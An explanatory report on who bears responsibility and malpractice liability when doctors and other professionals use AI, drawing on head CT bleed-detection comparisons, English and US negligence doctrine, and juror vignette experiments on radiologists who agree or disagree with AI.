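# Who answers for the outcome when professionals work with AI: responsibility, liability and job design in medicine and other professions

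## What does it mean to stay responsible when AI does part of the work?

A licensed professional usually answers for the work that goes out under their name. Radiologists sign scan reports, lawyers sign court filings, auditors sign opinions on company accounts, and engineers seal drawings. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does some of this work. It marks suspicious patches on scans, looks up treatments, writes notes and letters, and in a few areas of medicine makes a diagnosis by itself. Professionals mostly still sign, but it is less clear what their signature commits them to, and who else should answer when a patient or client is harmed.

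Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where doctors have taken up AI quickly. In a survey that Doximity, an online network for doctors, published in November 2026, more than half of US physicians said they use AI daily (Vaidya, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, 2026). Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing* similarly reports that 52% of doctors and 44% of nurses use generative AI every day. Both companies sell software to clinicians, so they have some interest in reporting high numbers.

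The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) is more useful because it broke the answers down by task. Its headline figure of 81% combines the 72% of physicians who use at least one AI tool in their practice with another 9% who weren't sure which tools their practice offers. In 2023, 38% used at least one. The most common use was summarizing medical research, at 39%. Some 30% used AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, 28% used it for visit notes and billing codes, and only 17% used it to help with diagnosis. So in early 2026, doctors who used AI were typically reading summaries or correcting drafts.

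Reading an AI summary can still change what happens to a patient. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, the number of US clinicians using OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers medical questions, rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About 52% of their queries concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment. Clinicians often asked about fields outside their specialty, where they are presumably less able to notice a bad answer.

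### Three meanings of one word

A patient arrives in an emergency department after a fall. A CT scanner takes X-ray images of the head in slices, a program checks the slices for bleeding inside the skull, and a radiologist reads them and reports to the emergency doctor. If the report misses a bleed, who is responsible?

In the plainest sense the radiologist is, because reading that scan was the radiologist's task. But people who ask the question often have accountability in mind, which is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. Here that could be the patient, the hospital or the board that issues medical licenses. Or they mean liability, the legal duty to compensate someone who suffered harm. Liability usually depends on negligence, a failure to take the care that the law requires, so a radiologist may have to account for a missed bleed and owe nothing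 for it. The money may also come from somebody who never saw the scan, such as the hospital that employs the radiologist. (The word has a moral use too, for deserving blame, and some philosophers argue that machines can cause harms for which it would be fair to blame nobody.)

Task, accountability and liability can fall on different people even without AI. At Södersjukhuset, a large emergency hospital in Stockholm, the on-call radiologist is typically a resident, a doctor still in specialist training. The resident reads a head CT first, on the night when the patient needs an answer. A fully qualified radiologist reads the same scan again within a few days to catch anything the resident missed.

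Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, compared first and second readers with three commercial bleeding detectors on 3,902 head CTs from late 2022. Bleeding was present in 176 of the scans. The first reader missed 24 of the 176 and raised 21 false alarms. The second reader missed 8. The best detector, made by Aidoc, missed 17 and raised 39 false alarms.

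That puts Aidoc roughly level with the first reader, but the two often missed different bleeds. Aidoc caught 17 of the first reader's 24 misses and missed ten bleeds that the first reader had found. Together they would have missed only seven, but Järlevi and colleagues assumed that the radiologist would accept every correct flag and dismiss every false one. Real radiologists will do somewhat worse. The true number of misses may also be higher for the readers and the programs alike, because nobody rechecked the scans that both readers and all three programs had marked as clean. The other two detectors missed 68 and 64 bleeds, and each caught just three of the first reader's 24 misses. The number of bleeds caught therefore depends heavily on which product a hospital buys, and the resident on call may have had no part in that choice.

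### Six ways to divide the work

"A radiologist working with AI" can describe very different jobs. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, sorts the arrangements into three broad modes: AI as assistant or second reader, AI that sorts or allocates cases, and AI that proposes something for a human to verify. Separating assistant from second reader is useful because the human sees the AI's output at a different point in each. Adding two arrangements in which the AI acts before any human has looked at the case brings the total to six.

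| Division of work | Example | What the human sees, and when | What the human can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises before the human decides | A doctor asks an AI service about drug options, then prescribes | The AI's suggestion, before making up their mind | The whole decision |
| AI gives a second reading | A radiologist reads a scan, then software shows its own findings | The case alone at first, the AI's findings afterwards | Their own finding, if nobody has acted on it yet |
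| AI sorts cases by urgency | Software alerts a stroke team to a scan that looks urgent | The case itself, sooner or later than otherwise | The reading, but not the wait |
| AI drafts and the human signs | Software writes up a consultation | A finished text, before it takes effect | Every word, until sign-off |
| AI acts and a human supervises many cases at a distance | Software adjusts insulin doses at home while one nurse watches over many patients | Alerts, samples and totals, mostly afterwards | Future cases, and past ones only by going back to the patient |
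| AI acts alone | Software diagnoses diabetic eye disease from a photograph | The result, once it is final | The treatment that follows |

Other classifications rank systems by autonomy. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* starts at zero, with the clinician in full control. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (2026) points out that a single ranking can hide a lot, and proposes describing separately what the machine can do, how far the work proceeds without human input, and who approves, overrides and stays accountable. These details matter in the head CT example.

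Suppose first that the program marks a suspected bleed and the radiologist sees the mark while reading. The radiologist still has the whole task, must account for the report, and is the obvious person to sue. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) eased its rules for programs that mark breast, lung and dental images, its order in the Federal Register (2020) specified that such a program is not meant to replace review by a qualified radiologist. But the mark influences where the radiologist looks. A Stockholm radiologist who looked only where Aidoc pointed would have missed the ten bleeds that the first reader found unaided.

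The software can also serve as a second reader, showing its findings only after the radiologist has finished reading. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of what a second reading can catch. In one, the software found and outlined a bleed on the right side of the head that the radiologist had not reported in a patient who had fallen. In another, the software found part of a small bleed that the radiologist had left out, but got its type wrong. The radiologist is still responsible in this arrangement, and may have more to explain. If the radiologist overrules a correct flag, the hospital may have a record of the disagreement, and the patient's lawyer will want to know the reason.

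Sorting scans by urgency is different, because the patient can come to harm even if the radiologist does everything right. Under the US rule, which FindLaw reproduces, triage software notifies chosen clinicians that an urgent scan is waiting. It may not mark a spot on the image or remove any case from the reading queue, and standard care remains the default for all cases. The FDA's *Product Classification* adds that the software passes on nothing else from its analysis. The FDA (2020) classified one bleeding detector, CuraRad-ICH, as triage software under this rule.

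If Stockholm had used Aidoc this way, the program would have flagged 198 scans as urgent, and 17 patients with bleeding would have stayed in the ordinary queue. They might have moved back slightly, because moving one scan up moves others down. If a radiologist reached one of those 17 patients' scans after two hours and read it perfectly, any complaint about the delay would point toward whoever set up the queue or chose the software or its alert threshold.

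When AI drafts the report, responsibility seems to return to one person. The program writes "no bleeding seen," and the radiologist compares the sentence with the images, edits it and signs. A professional who signs off on AI output adopts it as their own work, so the radiologist must account for sentences that no human wrote. Radiology is moving toward AI-drafted reports. Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, reported that the agency had given breakthrough designation to two products that interpret chest X-rays and draft the report for a radiologist to review.

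Most of the evidence on AI drafting comes from administrative tasks. In all eleven studies of these tasks that Strong and colleagues found, a human had to review and sign off on the output. In one, specialists who check medical records treated the software's billing codes as a rough draft and corrected them, taking full responsibility for the result. The review warns that such systems can create hidden checking work, and that checking can become passive. A signature doesn't show how long the signer spent checking.

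Supervising AI from a distance changes the professional's task. A program could, for example, report every scan it considers clean and send only the rest to a radiologist. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* describes a similar level of AI involvement, in which AI acts autonomously and the radiologist approves complex cases. Nobody proposed this for Stockholm, but Aidoc left 3,704 scans unflagged there, and 17 of them, about one in 218, contained a bleed. A supervisor who checked a hundred of those scans at random, and read them all correctly, would have had about a 63% chance of finding no bleeds. The supervisor can fairly account for how often they checked and what they did about the errors they found, but it is much harder to see how they could account for a particular patient's report that they never saw.

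Supervision gets even harder when software works through several steps. Digital Medicine Society's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026) describes systems that may generate hypotheses, suggest tests and propose a plan in sequence. An early error can carry forward into a plan that looks coherent but is clinically wrong, so a supervisor who sees only the final plan may not notice the error.

Finally, the program could send its report straight to the emergency doctor, with no radiologist involved. *Valuing diagnostic AI* describes an FDA-approved system that already diagnoses diabetic eye disease from images of the retina without immediate input from a clinician. If a head CT worked this way, the emergency doctor could question the result, order another scan or keep the patient overnight, but no one, including that doctor, would have had the task of reading the images. That would leave the company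 that made the program, the hospital that installed it and the doctor who relied on it to answer for the outcome, and each could plausibly blame the other two.

### The usual answer

Most people who write about AI in medicine say that the professional remains responsible. In a report that served as background reading for an American Medical Association meeting on the physician's role, the Digital Medicine Society wrote that accountability "has not shifted." Legal and professional standards still hold the physician responsible for a decision, even when AI informed it.

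Strong and colleagues reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025, of which only 27 discussed accountability at all. Thirteen papers agreed that the clinician remains responsible. Two noted that although clinicians keep the responsibility in principle, vendors, developers and the people who design hospital workflows increasingly influence what gets decided. Strong and colleagues call this a "responsibility-control mismatch."

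Thirteen papers is not many, and they mostly state positions. The review found that researchers often discussed accountability but rarely tested anything about it. It also excluded fully autonomous AI, where the usual answer, that the clinician is responsible, is hardest to apply. Some of the papers argue that clinicians should stay responsible because today's AI is too unreliable or too hard to explain. That is a good reason for now, but it gets weaker as the software improves.

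People often describe the responsible professional as the "human in the loop," but the Digital Medicine Society points out that this phrase gives only a position in the workflow. To oversee the software in practice, the human needs the time, information and authority to question it, and many current systems don't consistently provide them. On the night of the fall, the radiologist would be in the loop with either four or forty scans waiting, but with forty would have less time to question the software.

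The American Medical Association asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their willingness to adopt it. Clear liability rules ranked highest, with 31% of physicians putting them first.

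## When is a clinician negligent for following or rejecting AI advice?

Most of the liability rules that doctors want clarified are old. A patient who sues a doctor for negligence, also called malpractice, has to show that four things are each more likely than not: the doctor owed the patient a duty of care, the doctor breached it, the patient suffered harm, and the breach caused the harm.

Once a doctor has taken on a patient, the duty of care is rarely in dispute. If a radiologist misses the bleed in the patient who fell, the two sides will argue about breach and causation. The radiologist breaches the duty only by falling below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent member of the profession would do in the same circumstances. Competent radiologists miss some bleeds, so a miss isn't a breach in itself. AI may change the standard, so the two sides may also argue about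 whether a competent radiologist would have run the software and whether they would have believed it.

### How courts set the standard of care

In the past, American courts usually did not find doctors negligent if they followed customary practice. Under the "locality rule", courts also compared doctors only with others in the same or similar communities. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), describe how both protections weakened. Specialists now have to meet a national standard. By 2009 almost half the states had replaced custom with reasonable care, so courts there can find even a widespread practice negligent.

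The idea comes from a 1932 case about the *T.J. Hooper*, a tugboat that sailed without a working radio and so missed storm warnings. Tugboats didn't generally carry radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand ruled that the owners were negligent because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices."

To decide whether a doctor was negligent, English courts still start from what other doctors accept. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) describes the two leading cases. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy given without relaxant drugs or restraint. Doctors disagreed about those precautions, and the court held that doctors aren't negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must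 have a logical basis. The doctor in that case still won, but judges can now reject a medical consensus that lacks such a basis, for example because new technology has made it outdated.

English judges rely heavily on clinical guidelines, such as those from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which evaluates treatments and devices for the National Health Service. A doctor who followed the guideline has strong evidence of reasonable care, while one who departed from it will need to explain why.

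A search for judgments from 2025 and 2026 found none that decided whether a clinician was negligent for using AI or for following or rejecting its advice. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) mentions AI-related malpractice cases but doesn't name any. Sermo's *Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake?* describes the case law in 2026 as thin.

The lawsuit *Winters v. OpenAI* concerns medical advice that ChatGPT allegedly gave a Florida man. The suit accuses OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* warns that the same legal theories could expose clinicians who use AI tools to liability, but no clinician's negligence is at issue in the case. For now, any statement about when a doctor will be liable is a prediction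 of how courts will apply general rules.

### Eight outcomes for one migraine patient

The legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen used a simple example to make such a prediction. A doctor is treating a patient with chronic migraines. The standard treatment is "Oldrug," which has moderate side effects. "Newdrug" is approved only for a different use in cancer patients. Some studies suggest that it reduces migraines dramatically, but its side effects can be severe, so doctors generally avoid it for migraine. An AI system recommends one of the two drugs, and the doctor either follows the recommendation or prescribes the other drug.

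| | AI recommends | Is the AI right? | Doctor prescribes | Patient | Is the doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oldrug | Yes | Oldrug | Recovers | No |
| 2 | Oldrug | Yes | Newdrug | Suffers harm | Probably |
| 3 | Oldrug | No | Oldrug | Suffers harm | Probably not |
| 4 | Oldrug | No | Newdrug | Recovers | No |
| 5 | Newdrug | Yes | Newdrug | Recovers | No |
| 6 | Newdrug | Yes | Oldrug | Suffers harm | Probably not |
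| 7 | Newdrug | No | Newdrug | Suffers harm | Probably |
| 8 | Newdrug | No | Oldrug | Recovers | No |

Four of the patients recover and have nothing to sue over. Of the four who suffer harm, the two who took Newdrug would probably win and the two who took Oldrug would probably lose. The AI's advice makes no difference to any of these results, because you can fill in the table's last column from the drug and the outcome alone.

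This gives doctors a reason to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. If the AI recommends Newdrug instead of Oldrug, the standard treatment, following the advice adds legal risk and ignoring it adds almost none, even when the advice is good. Suppose the AI recommends Newdrug for 100 patients, and Newdrug would harm ten of them while Oldrug would harm twenty. A doctor who always follows the AI harms ten patients and could lose ten lawsuits, while one who always ignores it harms twenty and probably loses none. AI is still useful for finding the standard treatment quickly, but patients miss out when it could have led them to a better one.

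Price, Gerke and Cohen thought that two of the eight answers could change. One is row 7, where the doctor follows bad advice to use Newdrug. Many American courts apply a "respectable minority" or "two schools of thought" doctrine, which protects a doctor whose treatment has the support of a respectable minority of the profession. If enough competent doctors came to follow AI recommendations of this kind, the doctrine would protect the one who followed this recommendation, even though most doctors would still have prescribed Oldrug. The three scholars considered this the likelier change in the short term. (In an experiment by Tobia and colleagues, lay people already tended to excuse this doctor.)

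The other is row 6, where the doctor ignores good advice to use Newdrug and the patient suffers on Oldrug. If following AI became part of the standard of care, that doctor could be liable. Price, Gerke and Cohen thought this unlikely any time soon, because the same doctrine protects doctors who keep to an older practice. Froomkin and colleagues read the doctrine more narrowly. It applies where the evidence is disputed, they argue, and generally wouldn't protect doctors who refuse to adopt a demonstrably better new technique.

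The migraine example also involves a choice between treatments, whereas reading a scan does not. In *Burns v. Sobieraj*, a New York case that didn't involve AI, a doctor reviewed a series of lung X-rays and failed to identify an abnormality as potentially cancerous. The jury found him not negligent. As NY Daily Record (2026) reported, the appeal court reversed because the trial judge had wrongly instructed the jury on errors of judgment. That instruction applies only when there is evidence that the doctor considered and chose among several medically acceptable alternatives.

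A New York radiologist who overlooked a bleed that software had marked would probably face the same problem, because "bleed" and "no bleed" aren't two schools of thought about the same patient. Doctors who resist AI may therefore have less protection in diagnosis than in treatment, and software is most likely to outperform them first in diagnosis.

### When the software is better than the doctor

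Froomkin and colleagues argue that once a program is demonstrably better than doctors at some kind of diagnosis, malpractice law will require doctors to use it. They count a program as better if it significantly reduces either false alarms or misses without increasing the other, or if it improves on both. Doctors often have reasons to hold back from new medical technology, which may be expensive, need special training or have side effects that take years to show. Diagnostic software has fewer of these problems, because a small hospital can send its scans to a program that runs elsewhere, so doctors have few excuses for not using it.

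Another of Judge Hand's opinions gives a rough test. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the amount by which it would reduce the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < PL.

The Stockholm head scans show how this might work. Among 3,902 scans, Aidoc caught 17 bleeds that the first reader had missed, or one in about 230 scans. At an invented price of $5 a scan, and ignoring the cost of false alarms, Aidoc would be worth using if catching a bleed that night saved more than about $1,150 on average. The two weaker products each caught three of the first reader's misses, or one in about 1,300 scans, so at the same price each catch would have to save more than about $6,500 on average.

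History gives the argument some support. In 1910 a Washington court could treat the use of X-rays as extreme care. By 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could be enough to make a case of negligence, and by 1961 the requirement to use X-rays for injuries was clearly established. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court went further and held that an eye doctor should have given a patient under 40 a cheap glaucoma test, although the profession didn't routinely test people that young. But no other court followed *Helling* directly.

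Courts can also require a technology too early. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of babies' heartbeats during labor would halve deaths during birth and cases of cerebral palsy and intellectual disability. Later studies undermined those predictions, but Froomkin and colleagues note that related malpractice verdicts continued.

Froomkin and colleagues worry most about what happens once software outperforms doctors. A doctor who overrides a program with a better record takes a large legal risk if the patient does badly. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) also reports research suggesting that such doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. Because of this risk, doctors would learn to defer to the software, and hospitals would eventually employ fewer of them. Those who remained might lose the skill to catch errors. Future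 programs would then learn mostly from diagnoses that earlier programs had made. If those earlier programs consistently got a condition wrong, the medical records might contain no correct diagnoses of it for new programs to learn from. Froomkin and colleagues call this a "diagnostic monoculture."

They considered protecting doctors who overrule AI unless they are grossly negligent, but feared that doctors would then overrule it too often. They preferred to define the standard of care as AI plus meaningful review by a doctor. A doctor who overrode the AI would still have to show that the decision was appropriate, but disagreeing with the AI wouldn't in itself be a breach. They admitted that "meaningful" is vague, that courts would have to work out what it requires, and that paying for both the software and the doctor would be expensive. Society would also have to accept some worse outcomes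 now in exchange for a healthier system later, which would be hard to explain to a patient whose doctor wrongly overrode the AI.

Berz disagrees with the first step. Writing mainly about English law, she argues that AI's better average performance doesn't create a duty to use it. A program that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor, and it may do worse on patients who were rare in its training data. A test like Hand's also requires numbers that are often unknown for an individual case.

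Berz's point about this particular doctor is the weakest part of her argument. As she explains, the standard of care is objective, so a radiologist can't usually defend a mistake by pointing to personal limits. It would be odd if radiologists could refuse a useful tool because they might be better than average, especially as few can know whether they are. Her point about patients is stronger, because a program can improve average results while making more mistakes with a minority of patients. A doctor treating someone from that minority would have a good reason not to rely on it.

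Berz would create a duty to use a program only under certain conditions. Regulators must have approved it, though approval only permits doctors to use it. A body such as NICE or one of the medical Royal Colleges must also have endorsed it for the purpose. Doctors must be able to learn beforehand what the program is for, what data its makers trained it on and where it performs badly, which she calls "pre-deployment transparency." If these conditions are met, a doctor who doesn't use the program should have to explain why. The program might have been unavailable, the patient might have refused, or the case might have been outside the program's intended scope, but a general feeling of unease wouldn't be enough.

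A doctor has a duty to take a particular recommendation seriously only if the program also has what Berz calls "post-deployment interpretability," meaning that the doctor can understand, in clinical terms, why it produced this result for this patient. Along with a 72% risk of cancer, for example, the program might show that the lesion's size and growth drove the estimate, how uncertain the estimate is, and whether the patient is unlike those in the training data. Even then, the doctor could depart from the recommendation for a good clinical reason.

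Doctors need room to doubt even an accurate program. Berz gives the example of a breast cancer test that catches 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 9% of healthy women. If 1,000 women take it and ten have cancer, the test will flag nine of those ten and about 89 of the others, so only about one flag in eleven is correct. A doctor who orders another test before telling a flagged patient she has cancer is acting sensibly, but one who ignores the result may not be.

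Similar conditions apply when a doctor follows AI advice that turns out to be wrong. Berz imagines a program that fails to flag a brain tumor, so the doctor doesn't investigate and treatment comes too late. Relying on the program would normally look reasonable if NICE had recommended it. Relying on it would be harder to defend if the doctor had used it outside its intended scope, or if the patient's symptoms or other tests pointed to a tumor. If a mistake could be very serious and the program gives no explanation the doctor can understand, the doctor may have a duty to check the result by conventional means. Froomkin and colleagues also accept that following a clearly ludicrous diagnosis could be negligent, even after AI becomes the standard of care.

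Interpretability seems a demanding condition. Doctors prescribe drugs without being able to explain why they work for a particular patient, because good trials show that they do. Berz replies that drug regulation gives doctors an assurance that current AI rules don't. This supports demanding better trials of AI, but once those trials exist, there is less reason to demand explanations too. She also acknowledges that explanations and confidence scores can overwhelm doctors.

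Endorsement is the more convincing condition because it fits how medical standards have changed. Automated defibrillators became the standard of care for American first responders in 1988, when a working group of the American Heart Association endorsed them. Bloomberg Tax's *Medical Pros Risk Malpractice Suits by Avoiding AI Innovation* similarly predicts lawsuits for not using AI once professional groups write it into their guidelines. Froomkin and colleagues may well be right about where the law is heading, but Berz better explains what would have to happen first. However, her article does not cover generative AI, which includes many of the tools doctors now use to summarize research and draft notes.

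Doctors could face claims both for relying on an AI program that is wrong and for not using one that is accurate. *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care* (Aiersilan, 2026) proposes treating the doctor and the AI as a single responsible unit. That could encourage hospitals to plan how the two work together, but a patient can't collect damages from a unit, so a court would still have to decide which person or company pays.

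### Proving that the AI made a difference

Even if the patient who fell convinces a court that the radiologist should have used bleeding-detection software, the patient still loses unless using it would probably have prevented the harm. That depends first on whether the software would have detected the bleed. Aidoc caught 71% of the bleeds that the Stockholm first reader missed, and the other two products caught 12.5% each.

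The radiologist would also have had to believe the flag, and earlier treatment would have had to help. If the chances of those were 90% and 70%, the chance that the software would have saved this patient would be 71% × 90% × 70%, or about 45%. Every link is more likely than not, but the whole chain isn't. (The last two figures are invented.)

English judges are reluctant to settle causation with statistics alone. Berz discusses a 2002 case about heart and circulatory injuries, in which the court considered whether showing that oral contraceptives had doubled the risk would be enough to prove they were the cause. If a drug raises the risk of an injury from one in a thousand to more than two in a thousand, most of the people on it who suffer the injury wouldn't have suffered it otherwise. This reasoning requires sound and complete data, and even then it doesn't show which of those people the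 drug harmed.

Software has one advantage over a human witness because an expert can often rerun a program and get the same result, as Froomkin and colleagues point out. Someone could run the patient's scan through the same version of the software to see whether it marks the bleed. But this works only if the hospital or vendor kept that version, and some programs give different answers to the same input.

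Running the program again also doesn't explain why it made a mistake, which makes it harder for a patient to prove that a doctor was negligent in following bad advice. The patient has to show that a competent doctor would have noticed a problem and that this kind of error was foreseeable. A history of similar failures would help, but if nobody can say what caused the error, it is hard to tell whether earlier failures were similar. The hospital may blame the vendor's training data, while the vendor blames how the hospital set the program up.

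An unexplained error isn't enough to prove negligence, because even a well-tested program makes mistakes. But missing records may help the patient. In *Keefe v. Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), an employer had not carried out legally required noise assessments, so the court looked more favorably on the worker's evidence. In *Shawe-Lincoln v. Neelakandan* (2012), a call log was missing, but the judge declined to hold its absence against the defendant because nobody had a duty to keep it. Berz concludes that a court could draw conclusions in the patient's favor if a hospital failed in a duty to record what its AI recommended and how the doctor responded. The patient would still have the burden of proof.

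For the head CT, the useful records would be the radiologist's own reading, the software version and its output, when the radiologist saw that output, and why they accepted or rejected it. The European Union's AI Act will require organizations that use high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Patients often have years to bring a claim, so a hospital that keeps its logs for only six months could delete them before anyone sues.

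## Whom do jurors blame when AI was involved?

In most American malpractice trials, a jury hears medical experts from both sides and decides whether the doctor acted reasonably. There are no verdicts yet on doctors who followed or rejected AI advice, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge the doctor in short invented cases, called vignettes.

### When AI recommends a treatment

Price, Gerke and Cohen had predicted that a doctor's legal risk would depend on whether the doctor gave the standard treatment, whatever the AI advised. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this prediction on about 2,000 US adults in March 2020 and analyzed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an approved AI program to recommend chemotherapy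 doses. The program recommended either the standard dose of 900 milligrams every three weeks or a nonstandard dose five times as high. The doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose, and in every version the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

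Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts have no malpractice juries and rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| AI recommends | Doctor gives | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
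|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| High dose | High dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High dose | Standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose | High dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The AI's advice mattered more to the Americans in 2020 than the dose did. Either dose scored 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended it, while the standard dose scored only 0.68 points higher than the high one. So a doctor who gave five times the standard dose on the AI's advice scored higher than one who gave the standard dose against it. On Price, Gerke and Cohen's reading of the law, the first doctor would probably be liable and the second probably wouldn't.

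Tobia and colleagues concluded that lay people accept either providing standard care or following the AI's advice as a justification, and like it best when a doctor has both. A doctor therefore has a good legal reason to follow an AI that recommends standard care, but does not reduce the legal risk by rejecting a recommendation for unusual care.

The 2023 answers from US adults came out in the same order, and Tacconelli and colleagues count this as a successful replication, but the effects were much smaller. The AI's support made a difference of 0.42 points, about a third of the earlier figure, and the standard dose made a difference of 0.29. The effects may have shrunk because opinions changed, or because the two teams recruited people and worded the question differently. The later team also excluded nearly half of its US participants for not finishing or for failing attention checks. A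 court can't screen its jurors this way, although Tobia and colleagues got much the same result in 2020 when they included the people they had excluded.

German doctors were the most lenient group, and they rated the two doctors who followed the AI almost identically, even though one had given five times the standard dose. The German doctors who gave these ratings all worked at academic hospitals, so they may not judge as an experienced court expert would. German lay people gave more weight to standard care.

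All of these participants judged a doctor who had received AI advice. There was no comparison doctor without AI, so the ratings can't show whether agreeing with AI protects doctors or disagreeing with it hurts them.

### When AI finds what the radiologist missed

Michael Bernstein, who studies radiology at Brown University, and his colleagues included that comparison in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025. (The figures in the November 2026 news coverage of doctors who disagree with AI, including Bettelheim's, come from this experiment.) They recruited 1,334 English-speaking US adults, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. The participants considered lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed, which left the patient with irreversible brain damage, or a lung cancer, which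 killed the patient.

The experiment had five conditions. In one, the radiologist worked without AI. In two, the AI also missed the abnormality. In the other two, the AI found the abnormality but the radiologist still reported nothing. In one condition of each pair, participants also learned how often the AI made mistakes.

When the AI had flagged the brain bleed that the radiologist missed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 50.0% when the AI had missed it too. For the lung cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* reports that just over 56% sided with the brain-bleed patient when the radiologist had no AI. Compared with having no AI, rejecting a correct flag therefore raised the share siding with that patient by about 17 percentage points, while having an AI that also missed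 the bleed lowered it by only about six. At least for missed findings, disagreeing with the AI seems to hurt a radiologist's defense more than agreeing with it helps.

Participants gave the radiologist more credit when they knew the AI's error rates. Aidoc's results on the Stockholm head scans can illustrate the two rates Bernstein's team used. Its false discovery rate, the share of its flags that were wrong, was about 20% (39 of 198). Its false omission rate, the share of unflagged scans that should have been flagged, was about 0.5% (17 of 3,704).

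The false discovery rate matters when a radiologist overruled a flag, because it indicates how often overruling one would have been right. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, telling participants the AI's error rates made them judge radiologists who had contradicted it less harshly. The false omission rate matters when both the radiologist and the AI missed the bleed. Brown University reports that half of participants sided with the patient in that case, compared with a third when they were told the rate.

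Bernstein suspects that people tend to think "AI is magic" and judge radiologists less harshly once they learn that AI makes mistakes. That explanation is plausible for the false discovery rate. A low false omission rate could help the radiologist for nearly the opposite reason. If the program rarely misses a bleed, one it did miss was probably hard to see.

In a real trial, the two sides would also argue about which error rate to use. Suppose a clinic ran Aidoc on the same number of scans, with the same accuracy, but bleeds were a tenth as common as in Stockholm. The program would flag about 16 real bleeds and 41 scans with no bleed, so its false discovery rate would be about 72% instead of 20%. A radiologist's lawyer would want the jury to hear the clinic's own figure, but many clinics may never have measured it.

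### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein and colleagues tested another possible defense in a March 2026 study in *Nature Health*. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the vignette, in which a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The treating doctor needs a CT scan to rule out a bleed before giving t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can worsen bleeding. The AI flags the scan as abnormal, the radiologist reports no bleed, and the drug causes irreversible brain damage.

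Each of the 282 participants read one of two versions. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, knowing that the AI had flagged it, and 106 of 142 participants (about 75%) sided with the patient. In the other, the radiologist read the scan before and after seeing the AI's result, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. Of the participants who read this version, 74 of 140 (53%) sided with the patient, which is close to the figure for a radiologist working without AI in the 2025 experiment.

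It is odd that a radiologist who missed the bleed twice looked better than one who missed it once. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward a deliberate process and may see a single reading as passive deference to the AI. The second part of that explanation doesn't fit the vignette, because the radiologist who read once had overruled the AI. Perhaps a first reading without AI persuades people that the radiologist had an independent opinion to weigh against the flag. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that the study did not ask participants for their reasons. The study also did not test whether a second reading helps when the AI misses the bleed too.

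### Do people expect superhuman judgment?

In a 2025 opinion article in *JAMA Health Forum*, Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers argued that AI places an "almost superhuman" burden on doctors. Hospitals expect doctors to use AI to reduce errors, but doctors must work out for themselves when to trust it. They can go wrong by following bad advice or rejecting good advice, and often they can't see how the program reached its answer. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) quotes the complaint Myers often hears from doctors: "Sometimes it's right and sometimes it's wrong, and I don't know when or why."

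The three argue that blame shifts to the doctor because people still see the doctor as the one in control. They cite research in which people consistently held physicians more liable than AI vendors, hospitals or regulators. Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* (2025) calls the doctor's position "no-win." Myers compared it to expecting pilots to design their aircraft while flying it.

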